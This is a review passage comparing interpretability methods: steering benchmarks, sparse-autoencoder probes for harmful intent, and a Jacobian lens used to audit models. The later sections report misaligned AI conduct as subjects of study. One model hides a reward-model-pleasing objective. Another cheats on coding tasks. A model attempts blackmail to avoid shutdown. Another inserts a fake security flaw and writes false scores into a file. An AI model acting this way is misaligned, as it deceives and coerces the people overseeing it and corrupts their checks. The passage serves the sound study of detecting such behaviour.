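An unreliable steering vector can still be the best tool for a task, so evaluating it requires comparing its failures with those of the alternatives. Most published comparisons are between mean-difference vectors or probes and sparse autoencoder features. Attribution graphs use features as parts of circuits, but detecting or steering a concept with a single feature treats it as a direction and ignores its connections. These experiments therefore compare ways of finding a direction and provide little evidence about circuits.

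### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

The largest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark used to score RePS and MetaSteer. It tested about a dozen methods at two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, sampled from a public list of labels for Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for these models.

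For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that contained it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as examples without it. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense (for example, a savings bank when the concept is river banks). In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions were used to choose the strength and the other five to score it.

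Under AxBench's harmonic-mean score, a fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
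| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting worked best for steering, while the mean-difference vector, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first in detection. The linear probe was nearly useless for steering, much like the logistic-regression direction in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

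A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the detection test, so most of the test evidently doesn't require access to a model's activations. The result is also a limited test of LAT, because Zou and colleagues first place each text in a template about the concept. Wu and colleagues left out that step and applied only the later ones, to activations from plain instructions and responses.

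Later work changed the ranking. In AxBench, a steering vector trained to make example responses more probable scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the larger one. In the RePS experiments, a vector trained for the same goal scored 0.663 and 0.788 at those layers. The low AxBench scores were therefore due much more to how the vector was trained than to any limit on what one added vector can do. MetaSteer has since scored higher than prompting on both models, although it uses adapters throughout the network rather than a single direction.

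Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended sparse autoencoders by giving their features better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, predicted a tag whenever this share passed a threshold, and looked for the tag that the feature predicted best. Their score penalises false alarms heavily, with one false alarm counting about as much as ten misses for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. They discarded features with little effect on the output and rare tags, then kept the 50 best matches.

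Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features matched AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but scored below prompting. This supports Wu and colleagues' suggestion that poor labels had limited the features' performance. The scores aren't directly comparable, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched their tags, while AxBench sampled its concepts at random. The simpler labels also raised the scores for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them, but AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept.

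Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their method with a mean-difference vector computed from the same tagged posts. They took the scores for most other methods from AxBench, so we don't know whether their labels would have improved a simpler direction just as much.

### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task on which they expected sparse autoencoders to do well. A probe trained on thousands of activation values can exploit accidental patterns in its training data, such as punctuation. If an autoencoder has features for the relevant concepts, a probe that uses only a few of those features should be less able to exploit such patterns and work better on unfamiliar data.

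Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants to do harm, using 4,046 examples. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

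An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. Probes on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar test, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

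Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC on the unfamiliar test fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the chat-trained ones. On familiar data it fell by less than 0.003. They couldn't tell whether better autoencoders would fix this or whether harmful intent isn't a combination of a few basic concepts.

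The features did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of those that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without autoencoders could also expose such problems.

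This is good evidence that linear probes were the better choice for this task. It is a poor measure of how much better, because the probes' baseline score was nearly perfect and another method could hardly have beaten it. The score also doesn't show that linear probes have solved misuse detection in general. In Kramár and colleagues' later tests on Gemini, a linear probe missed almost half of the disguised cyberattack requests.

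### Finding a hidden objective

A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, but an auditor may not know what a model is hiding. To test this situation, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the reward models used in its training had certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and to satisfy those biases while concealing this objective from users. Teams with different levels of access then tried to discover the objective. Semantic search, which doesn't examine the model's activations, was a good baseline, so an auditor's success with a sparse autoencoder is weaker evidence for the autoencoder than it first seemed.

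In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a top-down method on the same model. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary without any labels. To compute it, they measure how a small change to an activation at layer l changes the final activations at the same position and every later one, and average the resulting matrices over a thousand prompts. If J is the average matrix and γ(y) is the output vector for token y, then, leaving aside the rescaling step, the lens gives that token the score

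γ(y)·(Jh).

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose an activation is (0,3), later layers on average swap its two numbers, and the output vector for "spider" is (1,0). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens swaps the numbers first, which gives (3,0) and a score of 3. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

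Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the start of responses from the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 tokens, even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a comparison model without the objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the model with the objective.

This result is promising, but the test was easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew the objective and counted the two words that described it. An auditor would have to notice those words among many others, including ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and would still not know about the chocolate.

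Their second test used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary programming requests, and these words were essentially absent when the lens was applied to a clean version. They were already common in a version that had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. The lens can therefore show what a model has learned about, but an auditor would need other evidence to establish what the model tends to do.

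### Evaluating frontier models

Anthropic has tried these methods on its commercial models as well as on models trained to misbehave. In an experiment described in the last section, steering suppressed Claude 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

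They then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. Recognising the test was therefore probably one reason the model behaved well, although it still did not attempt blackmail in the large majority of runs. As with the earlier steering test, part of the change might come from disturbing the model in general. Removing the directions for unrelated words would help to separate that effect from the effect of no longer recognising the test.

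The lens can also help people interpret odd behaviour. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing, describes a case where an auditor supplied invented search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them and reported other invented findings. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens inside the search results, the top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

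The lens was also applied to cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a security flaw in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers.

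Such readings could help a reviewer find the important part of a long transcript, and they take little compute because the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. They don't establish intent by themselves, because "fake" could describe either the model's plan or the material it was given. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. It can miss ideas that have no single-token name, and bad behaviour that the model has learned well might never make the relevant words appear in the readings.

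### Following a computation

Circuit tracing has its clearest advantage in explaining how a model reached an answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is good evidence that the model computed them in that order, and activation patching confirmed it. But the lens doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17. The attribution graph for 36 + 59, described earlier, separates a path for the last digit from others that estimate the size of the sum. Because the models and problems were different, these examples show what kind of explanation each method gives, but not which is more accurate.

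Researchers can still use directions to show that an intermediate step affects the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken step produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This resembles replacing "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas example, and it doesn't identify which parts of the model computed "spider" or turned it into a number.

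Experiments suggest that much of a mean-difference direction for these unspoken steps may be irrelevant to the reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues split each direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28% of prompts, and on only 6% when they stopped the remainder from changing the relevant J-lens readings in later layers.

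Some computations don't use these directions. When the model continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers in the forties with those that represent numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Explaining the line break therefore requires looking for other directions or tracing the components that produce it.

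Circuit explanations also have weaknesses. In the discussion thread *SAE vs. RepE*, one participant cited an experiment that replaced Texas with China in the Dallas example by multiplying the "China" features by 8 and the "Texas" features by −2. If the features represented the two places cleanly, setting the "Texas" features to zero should have been enough. The need for a negative value suggests that the features don't represent the places cleanly, or that the intervention works partly by pushing directly against "Austin". The criticism is reasonable, but it casts more doubt on the exact role of each feature than on the existence of an intermediate step.

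The two approaches can also support each other. After finding the J-lens directions, Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy them between token positions. When the researchers added a concept to the model's activations, the model could report it 54% of the time. Disabling the top 1% of heads cut that rate to 9%, while disabling equal numbers of random heads had no such effect. The researchers thus used the lens to find what information to look for, then tested heads to identify some of the components that carry it.

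### The dispute over priorities

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up search for a model's internal mechanisms. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field was unlikely to reach its goal and had produced almost nothing useful so far.

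They argue that an advanced model can't be compressed into the kind of explanation people want, one short enough to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, and in their view, if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been enough. A short explanation will therefore omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against a complete and short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, such as the 12-node circuit for closing strings. The argument also applies to the top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. An honesty score compresses a model's activity into a single number, and a single direction leaves out unusual cases such as the anti-steerable inputs.

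For the claim about usefulness, they list disappointments from the past decade, most of which didn't involve circuits:

| Example | Problem they cite | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Image-model neurons often respond to several unrelated things | Single neurons |
| Saliency maps | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised a model's layers | Which parts of an input matter |
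| A neuron in the language model BERT | Its apparent meaning vanished on another dataset | A single neuron |
| DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model | Months of work, and worse results after a small change in the task's format | A circuit |
| Sparse autoencoders | A simple baseline detected harmful intent better | Features used as detectors |

The Chinchilla study is the relevant evidence against circuit analysis, and it supports two serious complaints, that the method takes a lot of labour and that its explanations hold only for one format. The autoencoder result is also somewhat relevant, since attribution graphs use similar features. Smith and colleagues say that neither autoencoders nor related methods such as transcoders are likely to transform the field soon. But a feature that detects harmful intent poorly can still help explain how a model adds two numbers.

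In their replies, practitioners conceded more about autoencoders than about the field as a whole. Smith and colleagues had already cut back their own work on autoencoders and said that researchers had probably overinvested in them, but kept them as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour. Participants in *SAE vs. RepE* saw no reason why autoencoders and representation engineering couldn't both be useful. One participant wanted to fix known faults in autoencoders and compare them with strong baselines, and was still hopeful about methods that find a model's features without labels.

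Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had also given up on fully reverse-engineering models. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, the more modest hope is to identify most of the concepts a model is using most of the time and fill the gaps with other methods. That December, the team made this its official policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which says the team now chooses problems that matter directly for the safe development of advanced AI and measures progress on stand-ins for those problems, called proxy tasks. Much of the proposed work falls outside mechanistic interpretability.

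The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly argues that researchers should judge explanations partly by what people can do with them. Critics of the change worry about what such tests leave out. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted the effects of his theory. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

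Most research without an obvious use never becomes a breakthrough, so the example of Newton doesn't help anyone choose among research programmes, though it is a fair warning against demanding immediate applications. Proxy tasks can show that a favourite method doesn't work, but they measure only how well a method performs. A linear probe can outperform other methods at detecting harmful intent without anyone learning how the model recognises harm, so the result is no evidence that such understanding is impossible or worthless.

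A test of circuits on a practical task against a strong baseline would help most. A participant in the discussion of *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* asked for something close to this, namely tasks that become possible because someone has found a good circuit. Gao and colleagues came closest in their work on nested lists, where they used a circuit in a small sparse model to predict an error that ordinary models also made. However, they didn't test whether someone without the circuit could have found the error just as easily.
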